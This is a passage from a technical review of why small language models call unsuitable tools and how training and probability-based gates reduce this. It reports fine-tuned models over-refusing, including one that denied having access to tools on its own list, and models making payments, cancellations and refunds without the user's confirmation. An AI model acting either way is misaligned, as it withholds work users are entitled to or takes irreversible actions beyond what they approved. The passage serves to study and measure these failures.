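| One replaced | 32.1% | 23.2% | 29.9% |

Replacing one parameter roughly halved the rate of false calls, although the tool could not answer the request before or after the change. This is good evidence that a match between the request's details and the tool's parameters causes false calls. But after the replacement, the models still made false calls on a quarter to a third of the requests, far more than with random tools. The shared topic and the parameters that still matched probably each account for some of these calls.

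Shared wording alone does not seem to explain the false calls, although a tool with matching parameters also has more words in common with the request. Liu and colleagues tested this by moving details out of the parameters and into the tool's description. For example, a tool that recommends sandals, with parameters for gender and foot condition, became a tool that recommends men's sandals, with a parameter for foot condition only. As they moved one to four details in this way, Qwen3-4B's false-call rate fell from 89.8 to 65.1 percent, even though the average similarity between tool and request, measured with embeddings, rose from 52 to 63 on a scale of 100.

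### Competing pathways in the attention layers

Liu and colleagues then looked for the parts of the models that produce the bias. A transformer passes information between tokens through attention heads, and Qwen3-8B has more than a thousand of them. For each pair of tokens, a head computes an attention weight that controls how much information flows from the earlier token to the later one. To see how much a weight matters, one could set it to zero and measure the change in the gap between the call token and the refusal tokens. There are too many weights to test one by one, so the researchers estimated all the changes at once from the gradient, the rate at which the gap changes with each weight.

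A weight might be important for reasons unrelated to the mismatch between tool and request, so they compared each example with an edited version that reversed the model's decision. Where the model had declined, they swapped in a tool that fits the request, such as one for PlayStation games. The weights that mattered more before the swap form what they call the semantic pathway, which checks the tool's purpose and pushes towards declining. Where the model had wrongly called a tool, they replaced one of the tool's parameters so that the model no longer called it. The weights that mattered more before that edit form the structural pathway, which matches details in the request to the tool's parameters and pushes towards a call.

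In Qwen3-8B, the semantic pathway is densest where the model processes the user's request. In the structural pathway, the last part of the prompt draws heavily on the instruction that specifies the call format. When the model made false calls, the semantic pathway was weaker and the structural pathway stronger than when it declined. Adding more matching parameters also strengthened the structural pathway relative to the semantic one.

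This correlation could be a by-product of the decision, so the researchers altered the pathways directly. They multiplied the semantic weights by 1.1 to 1.5 and the structural weights by 0.5 to 0.9, then tested the result on templates they had not used to find the pathways. False calls fell by about 80 percent overall. Qwen3-4B's false-call rate fell from 37.6 to 8.3 percent on the basic dataset, and from 89.8 to 36.0 percent with four extra parameters.

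Accuracy on ordinary tool-use tasks changed little in most models, though Qwen3-8B's score on single calls dropped from 71 to 67. The researchers wanted a setting that disturbed no more than 3 percent of decisions on tools that did fit, but they found none for Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, and had to relax the limit to 6 percent. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged but needs software that can alter attention while the model runs.

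Prompting helped less than the attention method, which lowered the false-call rate by 46 percentage points on average. Adding an instruction to point out when no tool can be used lowered it by 11 points on average and had almost no effect on ToolACE-2.5 and Watt-Tool. Adding a complete example of a correct refusal, with its tool definition, to the prompt for Qwen3-8B raised false calls on the basic dataset from 30.4 to 63.7 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that the additional complete tool definition strengthened the bias.

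All five models have between 4 and 14 billion parameters. In a further test, Qwen3-32B had a false-call rate of 62.2 percent with one extra parameter, slightly above Qwen3-4B's 60.4 percent, so the bias doesn't shrink steadily as models grow. These results give no reason to expect the bias to disappear in models smaller than 4 billion parameters, but Liu and colleagues tested none. They also don't establish whether the bias comes from general pretraining or from later training on tool use.

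Lee's results give indirect information about smaller models. The MetaTool items have no parameters, so a request's details have nothing to fill. Yet when Lee limited the output to tool names and "None", Qwen3-0.6B named an unsuitable tool for 64.5 percent of the English requests that no tool could serve, and Qwen3-1.7B did so for 49.5 percent. The restriction caused part of this, but small models evidently don't need matching parameters to choose a tool that doesn't fit.

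### Familiar tools and familiar names

Training on a narrow set of tools can also make a model worse at choosing among others. After Google fine-tuned FunctionGemma on seven phone actions, its accuracy on another set of fifteen fell from 29.3 to 17.2 percent. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee presume that confident calls to familiar tools caused the drop, but they report no probabilities to show how confident the model was.

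Some of the results fit this explanation. Google's training set has a function called turn_off_flashlight, while the new test has one called turnOff_light. The model got all 52 requests in this category right before the narrow training, but only 28.8 percent afterwards. A model that wrote the old name would fail these requests, because the test accepts only the name on the list.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Accuracy on opening an app, which was not among Google's seven actions, rose from 4.3 to 29.2 percent. The seven did include sending an email, under the same function name as in the new test, and the fine-tuned model got 96.3 percent of email requests right in Google's own test. In the new test, it got none of the 29 email requests right, even when a missing optional setting was not counted as an error. The model may therefore have learned to depend not only on familiar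 function names but also on other features of its training prompts, such as the particular set of tools they listed.

Every request in the experiment had a tool that could serve it, so the experiment concerns unfamiliar tools and doesn't measure how often the model calls something when it should decline. The familiar function that Rezagholizadeh and Samiee mention, which opens the Wi-Fi settings, wasn't on the list of fifteen, so ordinary validation would reject a call to it.

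Tool names also affect whether a model declines a request. Lee, Song and colleagues renamed the tools in MetaTool to suit each model (*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, 2025). They gave the model a tool's description, had it propose 32 names, and chose the one with the most close variants among the other proposals. The idea is that a model repeatedly produces similar names when that naming pattern was common in its training data.

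After the tools were renamed, with no change to what they did, Llama 3.2 3B correctly answered that no tool was suitable for 60.6 percent of the out-of-scope requests, up from 43.6 percent. Qwen2.5-3B, which was already good at this, improved only from 83.6 to 86.2 percent.

More familiar names led to fewer mistakes here, unlike in the FunctionGemma result. The offered names became familiar in this experiment, whereas Google's training made a different set of names familiar. Across the tests, the renaming also cut calls to plausible but unlisted tools by 80 percent. In both experiments, models seem to do worse when the names they have learned compete with the names in the prompt.

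### Calling to make up for weak reasoning

Zeng and colleagues instead propose that models call irrelevant tools to compensate for gaps in their own reasoning. They treat these calls as one form of tool overuse, along with redundant calls, which a model makes when it could have answered by itself. Their direct evidence is a set of BFCL irrelevance scores, which don't show why the models made false calls.

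Zeng and colleagues studied the causes of overuse by looking at redundant calls to a Python interpreter on maths problems. If models called tools to make up for weak reasoning, they should call more often on problems that they can't solve alone. The experiments classed a school maths problem as easy if the model could solve it without tools in at least half of eight attempts, and as hard otherwise. Qwen3-8B fitted the explanation, making 0.56 calls per easy problem and 0.92 per hard one. Llama 3.2 3B did not, making 0.70 calls per easy problem and 0.58 per hard one. Having the tool available also cut Llama's accuracy on easy problems from 88.6 to 39.4 percent.

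A finer measurement, with 1,024 attempts per problem, found no consistent relation between how often a model could solve a problem and how often it used the tool. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90 percent of the time, and often made none on problems it almost never solved. Zeng and colleagues conclude that models estimate their own knowledge poorly. This is a weaker claim than that models call tools to compensate for gaps in their knowledge, because a model that can't identify those gaps can't be calling tools to fill them.

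They also blame training that rewards only correct final answers. In their analysis, calling a tool pays off when

P(correct with tool) − P(correct without tool) > (λ / R) × (extra cost of the call)

where R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight that training gives to cost. Suppose a call raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.01, the reward is 1 and the weighted cost is 0.05. The call isn't worth making. If training ignores cost, λ is 0 and the same call pays off, as does any call with the slightest benefit.

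Results from training are consistent with this. When only correct answers were rewarded, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem, and the 3-billion-parameter version increased its tool use especially quickly. A penalty of 0.05 per call later reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 5.1 rounds to 1.7, and its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

But the Nintendo tool can't help with a PlayStation question the way a Python interpreter can help with maths. When a tool can't help, the left side of the inequality is at most zero, so a reward for correct answers gives the model no direct reason to call it. Such training could still encourage false calls if the model learned a general habit of calling tools and never saw one that didn't fit. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this.

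### How to tell the explanations apart

The SABEval results are evidence against compensation as the main cause. The random and sibling tests used the same requests, so the models needed outside help equally in both, yet they almost never called the random tools. Needing help may make a model more likely to call a tool that looks right, but it isn't enough to cause a call by itself.

Weak reasoning could also cause false calls, if the model fails to work out that a Nintendo tool can't check PlayStation prices. On a sample of SABEval, letting the Qwen3 models write out their reasoning first cut false calls from 47.2 to 30.8 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 50.8 to 29.2 percent for Qwen3-14B. But replacing just one of the tool's parameters, with no written reasoning, brought Qwen3-8B down to 21.6 percent, so the fit of the parameters made more difference than the extra reasoning.

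A more direct test of compensation would keep the unsuitable tool and its matching parameters but vary whether the model can answer the request without a tool. If models call tools to compensate for being unable to answer, false calls should be rare on questions they can answer reliably and common on the rest. If the rates are about the same, the compensation theory is wrong. Researchers could also ask the model separately whether the tool can serve the request. A model that answers no and still calls the tool can detect the mismatch but doesn't use that information when choosing the first token. Probes of its hidden states could look for the same information without relying on its answers.

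The familiarity explanation still needs a test that gives FunctionGemma the same out-of-scope requests before and after the narrow training and counts its tool calls. Calls to offered tools should be counted separately from calls to tool names that were learned in training but not offered, because validation already stops calls to tools that aren't offered.

The edits to tool parameters also need repeating on models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. A developer can do this on a small scale with an app's own tools: write requests that a tool almost serves, then count the false calls before and after replacing one of the tool's parameters. Changing only the tool's name would test the effect of familiarity in the same way.

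## Training a small model to decline

Fine-tuning can reduce false calls without adding a gate by making the model's first token more likely to start a text reply instead of a call. The hard part is doing this only for requests that no offered tool can serve.

### How declines get into the training data

A training example for function calling consists of a tool list, a request and the reply the model should give. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes that reply more probable by minimizing the average of −log p over the reply's tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. Training on a reply that opens with the call marker makes the marker more likely after similar prompts, while training on one that opens with "I can't" makes the marker less likely, because the probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to 1.

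Most public tool-use datasets consist largely of calls. Developers can add declines using the same methods that produce out-of-scope benchmark items, such as deleting the right tool from the list. Some datasets also contain unplanned declines because the model that generated the conversations refused a request.

Filtering training data can also remove examples of declining by accident. *Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B* (Saidzoda, Maxudov and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2.6-billion-parameter model adapted to tool calling in Tajik. The filter on its training data kept only conversations that contained a tool call and discarded 15,144 others from one public dataset. The model declined 18 of 29 out-of-scope requests in English before the training and 9 afterwards. It then declined only 2 of the same requests in Tajik. Its accuracy on English calls hardly changed. Saidzoda and colleagues consider the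 filter a likely cause of the drop in declines but have not tested this.

SFT uses only good replies. Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For an out-of-scope request, the preferred reply is a decline and the rejected one is a call. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before the training:

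loss = −log σ(β × (change in log-probability of the preferred reply − change in log-probability of the rejected reply))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and β is a constant, often 0.1. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a decline from −12 to −10 and lowers that of a call from −5 to −8. The changes are +2 and −3, so with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to −log σ(0.5), or 0.47. But the call is still more probable than the decline, so a falling loss doesn't guarantee that the model declines.

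### Hammer's deleted functions and masked names

In *Robust Function-Calling for On-Device Language Models via Function Masking*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained Hammer, a family of models with 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, intended for phones. They started with a public set of 60,000 function-calling examples and noticed that as models learned to make accurate calls, the models got worse at recognising when no function fitted. To counter this, they copied 7,500 of the examples, deleted the correct function from each copy's list of available functions, and changed the target reply to an empty list, which means no call.

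With these examples, the 7-billion-parameter model declined 745 of 1,115 out-of-scope requests, up from 16 without them. Wrong declines rose only from 0 to 35 among nearly 2,500 requests that a function could serve.

Lin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples and varied the share with a deleted function. A larger share improved irrelevance detection but made calls less accurate. The best overall result came at about 10 percent, though they warn that the best share may differ for other models and data.

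Their other change, function masking, stops the model from relying on familiar names. In about a third of the training examples, they replaced function and parameter names with random strings and made the same replacements in the target call. A function called get_weather might become qT7xLm2, so the model has to read the description to find out what the function does. Masking is less useful when descriptions are very short.

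The benefit for declining is less certain than the results on the 745 requests suggest. The next table gives irrelevance detection scores on BFCL, in percent, for the Qwen models that Hammer is based on, the same models fine-tuned on the original 60,000 examples without masking, and Hammer.

| Size | Before fine-tuning | Original examples, no masking | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 22.9 | 62.3 | 72.2 |
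| 4B | 66.6 | 58.2 | 68.7 |
| 7B | 61.3 | 76.8 | 72.9 |

At 7 billion parameters, the model trained on the original examples did better than Hammer. This is hard to reconcile with Hammer's 16 declines out of 1,115 (1.4 percent) when it had no deleted-function examples. Masking might explain the gap if it made the model more likely to call functions with unfamiliar names, but Lin and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

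### Supervised and preference training on When2Call

Ross and colleagues built a training set to go with their When2Call test, with the same kinds of items but different source questions. They used it on two NVIDIA models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and compared three kinds of training:

- The baseline was SFT on existing tool-calling data.
- The second version added 6,000 When2Call examples to the SFT data, divided equally among calls, follow-up questions and admissions that the tools can't help.
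- The third started from the baseline and added preference training, with a relative of DPO called reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO). Half of its data set the right kind of reply against a wrong kind, and the other half set a correct call against a damaged one, for example with a required argument missing.

All scores are percentages, and the calls are on BFCL's live prompts.

| Model and training | Correct calls | Irrelevance detection | When2Call |
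|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, baseline | 57.9 | 41.1 | 47.8 |
| 4B, SFT with When2Call | 51.7 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| 4B, RPO | 54.0 | 77.4 | 69.1 |
| 8B, baseline | 62.2 | 36.3 | 49.1 |
| 8B, SFT with When2Call | 57.5 | 61.0 | 68.2 |
| 8B, RPO | 62.5 | 78.1 | 70.0 |

Preference training improved irrelevance detection more than SFT did and lost fewer correct calls. Some of that advantage may come from the damaged calls, which the SFT version didn't have. Crude negative examples did worse. When Ross and colleagues paired tool lists with randomly chosen, unrelated instructions, the 4-billion-parameter model improved on When2Call but no longer called tools often enough on BFCL.

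The detailed When2Call results for the larger model reveal a cost that the BFCL scores hide.

| 8B model's choices | Baseline | SFT with When2Call | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| False calls on 1,295 requests that no tool can serve | 537 | 282 | 106 |
| Calls on 1,295 requests that a tool can serve | 1,261 | 1,143 | 992 |

RPO prevented 431 false calls but also 269 needed ones. On BFCL, the RPO model still made slightly more correct calls than the baseline. One possible reason is that training on damaged calls improved its arguments enough to make up for the calls it no longer made. Another is that testing with When2Call's ready-made replies underestimates the model. Its F1 score rose from 52.4 to 66.1 when it wrote its own replies and GPT-4 Turbo classified them.

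### Actions for changing tools and asking the user

A developer can give a model explicit actions to take when it shouldn't call a tool, instead of training it to decline in ordinary text. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) adds two such actions, ChangeTools for when the offered tools don't fit and TalkToUser for when the request lacks a detail. These actions would suit a router, because ordinary code can respond to ChangeTools by loading other tools or passing the request to a server.

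The training, called Relign, has three steps:

1. SFT on 10,000 tasks teaches the new actions. The researchers left 4,000 tasks unchanged, replaced the tools in 3,000 and removed required details from the other 3,000.
2. The trained model produces ten attempts at a time, and GPT-4o sorts the actions into correct calls, uses of the new actions, and hallucinated calls.
3. DPO on 14,000 to 19,000 pairs ranks a correct call above ChangeTools or TalkToUser, and both of those above a hallucinated call.

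This ranking discourages unnecessary declines as well as bad calls, because a correct call always beats holding back.

The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, more than most phones can run comfortably. The table shows the average share of each model's calls that were hallucinated, counting false calls, invented arguments and pointless repeats.

| Model | Baseline | SFT only | DPO only | Relign |
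|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA 7B | 56.5% | 29.0% | 41.1% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | 23.4% | 46.1% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.2% | 25.7% | 45.4% | 17.6% |

For Llama and Qwen, DPO alone achieved little, perhaps because a model rarely tries an action it hasn't learned. Like irrelevance detection, this measure favours a model that never calls a tool, but the trained models also completed more tasks, including those the tools could solve. More seriously, GPT-4o both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect its particular judgments. A human check found those judgments 92.7 percent accurate.

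When Xu and colleagues increased the baseline's ordinary training data from 1,000 to 5,000 examples, the model completed more tasks but made just as many hallucinated calls. With the amount of data fixed, larger Qwen2.5 models hallucinated less, over a range of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues don't report Relign results for models small enough to compare with Hammer-1.5B.

### Refusal phrases in public data

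Kovalenko and Redchych ran the most detailed experiments on a model that fits on a phone. They mainly wanted to teach Qwen3-4B to avoid wasteful calls and to ask before doing anything irreversible. They trained a LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) and left the original weights unchanged. The training data combined about 6,000 conversations from a simulated office assistant with 15,000 from three public datasets.

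In the table, correct calls and irrelevance detection are percentages on BFCL prompts written by the benchmark's developers. The last column counts payments, cancellations and refunds the model made without the user's confirmation, over 547 tasks in a simulated online shop. None of the shop's 17 tools appeared in training.

| Training data | Correct calls | Irrelevance detection | Unconfirmed destructive calls |
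|---|---|---|---|
| None (model as released) | 88.0 | 88.8 | 7 |
| Raw | 31.4 | 95.8 | 37 |
| Filtered | 84.8 | 75.0 | 24 |
| Filtered, with missing tools | 87.0 | 75.0 | 42 |
| Filtered, with near-miss tools | 86.7 | 89.6 | 64 |

Training on the raw data made the model decline far too often. On 400 simple Python requests, each with a suitable function, the original model always made a call, but the fine-tuned one answered 374 without a call. In 255 of those answers, it denied having access to a tool that was on its list. The likely source is about 780 public conversations, less than 4 percent of the data, that contain phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...". Tests in the simulated office did not reveal the problem, because the model completed 99.4 percent of its tasks there.

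Kovalenko and Redchych then removed 1,751 conversations with refusal templates and limited the number of public conversations that could open without a tool call. The model called tools again, but the change also removed the examples that had taught it to decline, so every remaining public conversation contained a call. The model now declined 180 of the 240 irrelevance prompts, compared with 213 before any fine-tuning. It called a tool for the internal rate of return when asked for the *external* rate, and a mortgage calculator when asked about compound interest.

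### Missing tools and near-miss tools

To restore the declines, they first tried removing the needed tool from a tenth of the office tasks (299) and making the target a short reply that named the missing capability. Irrelevance detection stayed at 75.0 percent, and on BFCL's live prompts it fell from 74.4 to 66.4. The examples did help with requests to reply to someone who had never written, which the model handled correctly 58 percent of the time, up from 19.

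The near-miss recipe used public data:

1. Take a request that the original conversation answered with a call, and remove all its tools.
2. Offer one to three tools from other conversations on a similar topic, leaving out near-duplicates of the right tool.
3. Give the result to the original Qwen3-4B. If it declines, keep the example and use its reply as the target.

The original model declined 3,831 of 6,000 candidates, and 1,500 of those declined replaced other public conversations in the training data. Irrelevance detection rose to 89.6 percent, level with the original model. On live prompts it reached 77.6 percent, below the original model's 81.1 percent.

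The last step probably removes many examples in which an offered tool could serve the request. It also removes every example on which the original model makes a false call, which are the examples the model most needs to learn from. The recipe is therefore better suited to restoring an ability that fine-tuning has damaged than to creating a new one.

The training also had a serious side effect, raising unconfirmed destructive calls from 24 to 64. Success fell from 32 to 7 percent on purchases and from 86 to 5 percent on refunds of delivered orders, because the model acted without asking. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that contrasting tools that fit with tools that don't made the model more decisive about calling a tool and less likely to ask for confirmation first. They trained each recipe only once, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

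They conclude that a model learns the cue in its examples rather than the general rule behind them. In the missing-tool examples, the cue was a tool missing from the office assistant's list. BFCL's irrelevance prompts lack that cue because they always include a plausible-looking function.

The explanation is plausible, but the two recipes differed in more than the cue. The missing-tool examples came from 299 tasks in one simulated office, while the 1,500 near-miss examples used many kinds of public tools. Hammer also learned to decline from examples in which the right function had been deleted from the list. Those examples covered many more tools, and the remaining functions may often have been near misses. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of both kinds of example, built from the same requests.

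### One request, three training examples

A developer can pair the request "Get my 40 euros back from the shoe shop" with different tools and use the same target reply each time: "I can't request a refund with these tools."

| Training example | Tools on the list | A rule that would produce the right reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tool absent | The shop app's usual tools, except the one for refunds | Decline if this familiar list lacks its refund tool |
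| Unrelated tool | A timer | Decline if the request and the tool share no topic |
| Near-miss tool | A money-transfer tool that takes an amount and a recipient | Decline if the tool does something other than what the user wants |

Suppose a user writes "Cancel the 40 euros I just sent to Ana" and the only tool is the money transfer. The rule about the shop's list doesn't apply, and the rule about topics doesn't trigger a decline because the request and the tool both concern money. Only the rule from the near-miss example gives the right answer. That example also works against structural alignment bias, because "40 euros" and "the shoe shop" fill both of the tool's parameters and the right reply is still to decline.

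The model could learn the wrong rule from the near-miss example, such as declining whenever the money-transfer tool is available. To prevent this, the developer can add an example with the same tool where the user says "Send Ana 40 euros" and the correct response is a tool call. Neither the tool nor the topic then predicts the right response, so the model has to compare what the user wants with what the tool does. For preference training, the developer can use the decline as the preferred response to the near-miss request and a transfer of 40 euros to the shoe shop as the rejected one.

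### Pairs that discourage refusals

Kovalenko and Redchych also tested whether training against bad replies could improve the filtered model. They tried unlikelihood training, which adds a loss of −log(1 − p) for each unwanted token, where p is the token's probability. The loss is 2.30 when p is 0.9 and 0.11 when p is 0.1, so it is largest for mistakes that the model is likely to make. They also tried DPO and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which limits how far training can lower the probability of a bad reply.

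The training used 7,580 pairs of good and bad replies, covering many kinds of mistakes, such as repeating an action or guessing a missing detail. About 1,000 pairs contrasted a needed call with a stock refusal. A control model had the same amount of further training on good replies only.

| Further training | Irrelevance detection |
|---|---|
| Control | 77.5% |
| DPO | 69.2% |
| Unlikelihood | 66.2% |
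| NPO | 58.3% |
| Unlikelihood, without the refusal pairs | 74.2% |
| Unlikelihood, refusal pairs only | 36.2% |

The refusal pairs made the model more likely to call tools in general but did not teach it when a call was appropriate. With only those pairs, it completed 87.8 percent of the shop tasks, compared with 83.7 percent for the control, because nearly all of those tasks needed a call. The same tendency hurt its performance on requests that no tool could serve.

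These results don't contradict the success of preference training on When2Call, where many pairs favored admitting inability over calling a tool. Kovalenko and Redchych had no pairs that contrasted an appropriate decline with a call to a near-miss tool, a gap they identify themselves.

### Smaller models

Fine-tuning on the filtered data harmed Qwen3-1.7B far more than Qwen3-4B. The table gives irrelevance detection in percent. The first figure for Phi-4-mini comes from the lenient parser.

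| Model | As released | Filtered data | Filtered, with missing tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.8 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 87.5 | 73.8 | 78.8 |
| Falcon3-3B | 34.6 | 34.2 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.2 | 35.4 | 43.8 |

Kovalenko and Redchych attribute the collapse of Qwen3-1.7B to the refusal filter. But they didn't train the smaller models on the raw data, so fine-tuning on so many calls could have caused the collapse even without the filter.

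Missing-tool examples raised irrelevance detection a little in the three smaller models, partly by making them call tools less often overall. In the simulated shop, Falcon3-3B's calls per task fell from 6.20 to 0.01, and its success rate from 35.4 to 17.4 percent. No one has reported results for the near-miss recipe on these models.

Even smaller models can learn to decline. Ganesan, Hariharan and Prabhurajhan (2026), in *HobbyLM*, describe a 500-million-parameter model that scored only 15.3 percent on irrelevance. Making longer, multi-turn conversations 21 percent of its training mix raised the score to 90.7 percent, but they found a tradeoff at this size between calling tools reliably and declining.

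### Over-refusal against false calls

Over-refusal means declining a request that an offered tool could serve. Whether a reduction in false calls is worth the extra over-refusals depends on how common out-of-scope requests are and how much each error costs. The training pays off when

(out-of-scope share) × (drop in false-call rate) × (cost of a false call) > (in-scope share) × (rise in over-refusal rate) × (cost of an over-refusal)

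RPO lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's false-call rate on When2Call by 33 percentage points, but it also lowered the rate at which the model made needed calls by 21 points. If 100 of every 1,000 requests were out of scope, RPO would prevent about 33 false calls and lose about 187 needed ones. That tradeoff would be worthwhile only if a false call did more than five times as much harm as a lost call. But nearly half of the lost calls became unnecessary follow-up questions, which usually inconvenience the user less than a refusal.

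Hammer's deleted-function examples perform much better. At the same share of out-of-scope requests, they would prevent about 65 false calls and cause 13 extra over-refusals. But that comparison starts from a model that almost never declined, so it had many easy mistakes to remove.

A model can score well on irrelevance and still reject many requests it should answer. xLAM-7B, an earlier function-calling model, scored 79.8 percent on BFCL irrelevance, above Hammer-7B's 72.9. On NexusRaven, a benchmark in which a function fits every request, xLAM wrongly rejected 186 of 318 requests, while Hammer wrongly rejected 14. Most of xLAM's rejections involved functions with five or more parameters.

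A user who sees an over-refusal can rephrase the request or open the app, but an unwanted payment may be hard to reverse. The 64 unconfirmed calls under the near-miss recipe are therefore more worrying than a few points of lost accuracy. The software that runs the calls can prevent such errors by requiring confirmation for every irreversible tool, regardless of how the model was trained.

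## Scoring a proposed call from the model's token probabilities

Software that asks the user to confirm every irreversible action interrupts them even when the call is clearly correct. A gate that scores each proposed call could limit these confirmations to doubtful calls. The gate runs after the parser extracts the call and before the application executes it. By then the model has assigned a probability to every token in the call, and the gates that need the least computation use only these probabilities.

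### Scores from a single call

Suppose a call has L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L, each of which depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. The negative log-likelihood of a token, −log pᵢ, is 0 when the model is certain and grows as the probability falls. A gate can combine these values in three ways:

- The sum, −(log p₁ + … + log p_L), measures how improbable the whole call is. Researchers call it G-NLL, for greedy negative log-likelihood, because the model writes the call greedily, always taking the most probable token.
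- The average divides this sum by L.
- The maximum keeps only the value for the least certain token.

The table applies them to three made-up calls.

| Call | Probability of the whole call | G-NLL | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, one at 0.6 and the rest near 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.026 | 0.51 |
| 5 tokens, one at 0.85 and the rest near 1 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.033 | 0.16 |
| 20 tokens, all at 0.975 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

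The first call has a 40 percent chance of coming out differently if the model samples its tokens. Yet its average log-probability, converted back into a probability, is 0.975, because the average includes nineteen near-certain tokens and only one doubtful one. The five-token call has a lower average, and so looks more suspicious, although it is far more probable. Averaging can change the ranking only between calls of different lengths, since dividing by the same L keeps the order.

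The maximum flags the first call, which has one doubtful token, but misses the third, where mild doubt is spread across the call. G-NLL flags both, but it also tends to flag long, correct calls because small doubts add up.

A developer can compute any of these scores without an extra run of the model, as long as the software reports token probabilities. Companies that serve large models often withhold these probabilities, but a developer who runs an open model on a phone can read them directly.

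### Scores from repeated calls

Other scores measure how much the call varies when the model writes it several more times, sampling each token according to its probability. Predictive entropy is the average negative log-likelihood per token over these samples. It does not account for whether two differently written calls do the same thing.

Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning. If group k has a share q_k of the samples' total probability, the score is −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + …). A simpler version, discrete semantic entropy, counts samples instead of adding their probabilities. Suppose that, of ten sampled calls for "Send Ana 40 euros", five list the recipient first, three list the amount first and two send 4 euros by mistake. Grouping by exact text gives shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and an entropy of 1.03. Grouping by parsed meaning ignores the order of named arguments, so the shares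 become 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy falls to 0.50.

P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the token "True" when it is shown its own call and asked whether the call is right, with "True" and "False" as the options. Of these scores, only P(True) comes from asking the model directly whether the call does what the user wanted.

### Results on wrong calls and false calls

Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, compared all of these scores on BFCL. They tested eight Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. They counted a call as correct if it matched BFCL's reference. The sampling scores used ten extra calls per request. P(True) also needed those ten calls, which its prompt listed as alternatives, and one more run for the judgment.

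A correct decline contains no call to score, so the researchers kept only the irrelevance prompts on which a model made a false call. This left between 37 (Qwen3-4B) and 215 (Qwen2.5-0.5B) of the 240 prompts. They mixed these false calls with the calls each model made on requests a tool could serve. The table gives the AUROC for telling bad calls from good ones, averaged over the eight models.

| Score | Extra runs | One suitable tool | One suitable tool, plus false calls | All solvable tasks, plus false calls |
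|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 0 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Maximum | 0 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Predictive entropy | 10 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy, exact text | 10 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy, parsed meaning | 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| P(True) | 11 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Length of the call | 0 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

G-NLL scored best in every column, though often by a small margin. Its lead over semantic entropy was clearest when false calls were included. With one tool per request, it beat the version of semantic entropy grouped by parsed meaning on all eight models. On solvable tasks alone, the differences between the two were not statistically significant.

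The 0.81 figure counts both false calls and calls with wrong arguments as bad. The models averaged about 95 false calls and a little over 30 wrong calls on the 400 solvable requests. Both kinds are compared with the same good calls, so 0.81 is the average of their separate figures, weighted by the number of calls of each kind. Since the figure for wrong calls is 0.77, the figure for false calls is roughly 0.82. G-NLL therefore scores a false call as more doubtful than a good one about four times out of five.

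### Leaving out the tokens that decide nothing

Many tokens in a call, such as an equals sign or the rest of a function's name once its first token is fixed, involve no real choice. Ye and colleagues tried restricting the scores to the tokens that determine whether to call a function, which function and parameters to use, what values to give them and when to stop. A few rules identify these tokens from the call's format. They made up 54 percent of the output in the Mistral model's format.

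This raised G-NLL's AUROC only from 0.81 to 0.82 on the tasks with one tool plus false calls, and the improvement was not significant across models. It improved calibration more, reducing the typical gap between G-NLL's implied probability and the observed accuracy on solvable requests from 0.147 to 0.091.

The maximum was better calibrated than G-NLL, with a gap of 0.075, or 0.053 when restricted to the same tokens. G-NLL multiplies many probabilities below 1, so it made calls look less reliable than they were, whereas the average made them look too reliable. Calls that P(True) scored around 0.2 were right about 75 percent of the time, but those it scored around 0.5 were right only 63 percent. Platt scaling can't correct this because its curve never changes direction.

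A developer may care more about the accuracy of the calls that a gate lets through. With one tool per request and the false calls included, about 75 percent of all calls were right. Withholding the 30 percent with the highest restricted G-NLL raised accuracy among the rest to about 85 percent. Out of 100 calls, the gate blocked about 15 of the 25 wrong ones and about 15 of the 75 right ones. On solvable requests alone, the same rule raised accuracy from just under 92 percent to 96 percent, but even more of the withheld calls were right.

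### Why sampling helps less with calls than with answers

Semantic entropy is good at detecting wrong answers to factual questions, but it does less well here because a tool list leaves a model little room to vary its output. Across the eight models, the average token had a probability of 0.97 in function calls and 0.71 in answers to Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Ten sampled calls fell into 3.4 groups on average, compared with 6.4 for ten sampled answers.

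Sampling measures small amounts of uncertainty only coarsely. If a call has a probability of 0.95, ten samples will all match it with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. When they all match, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for a call with a probability of 0.999. G-NLL distinguishes the two calls, giving 0.051 for the first and 0.001 for the second.

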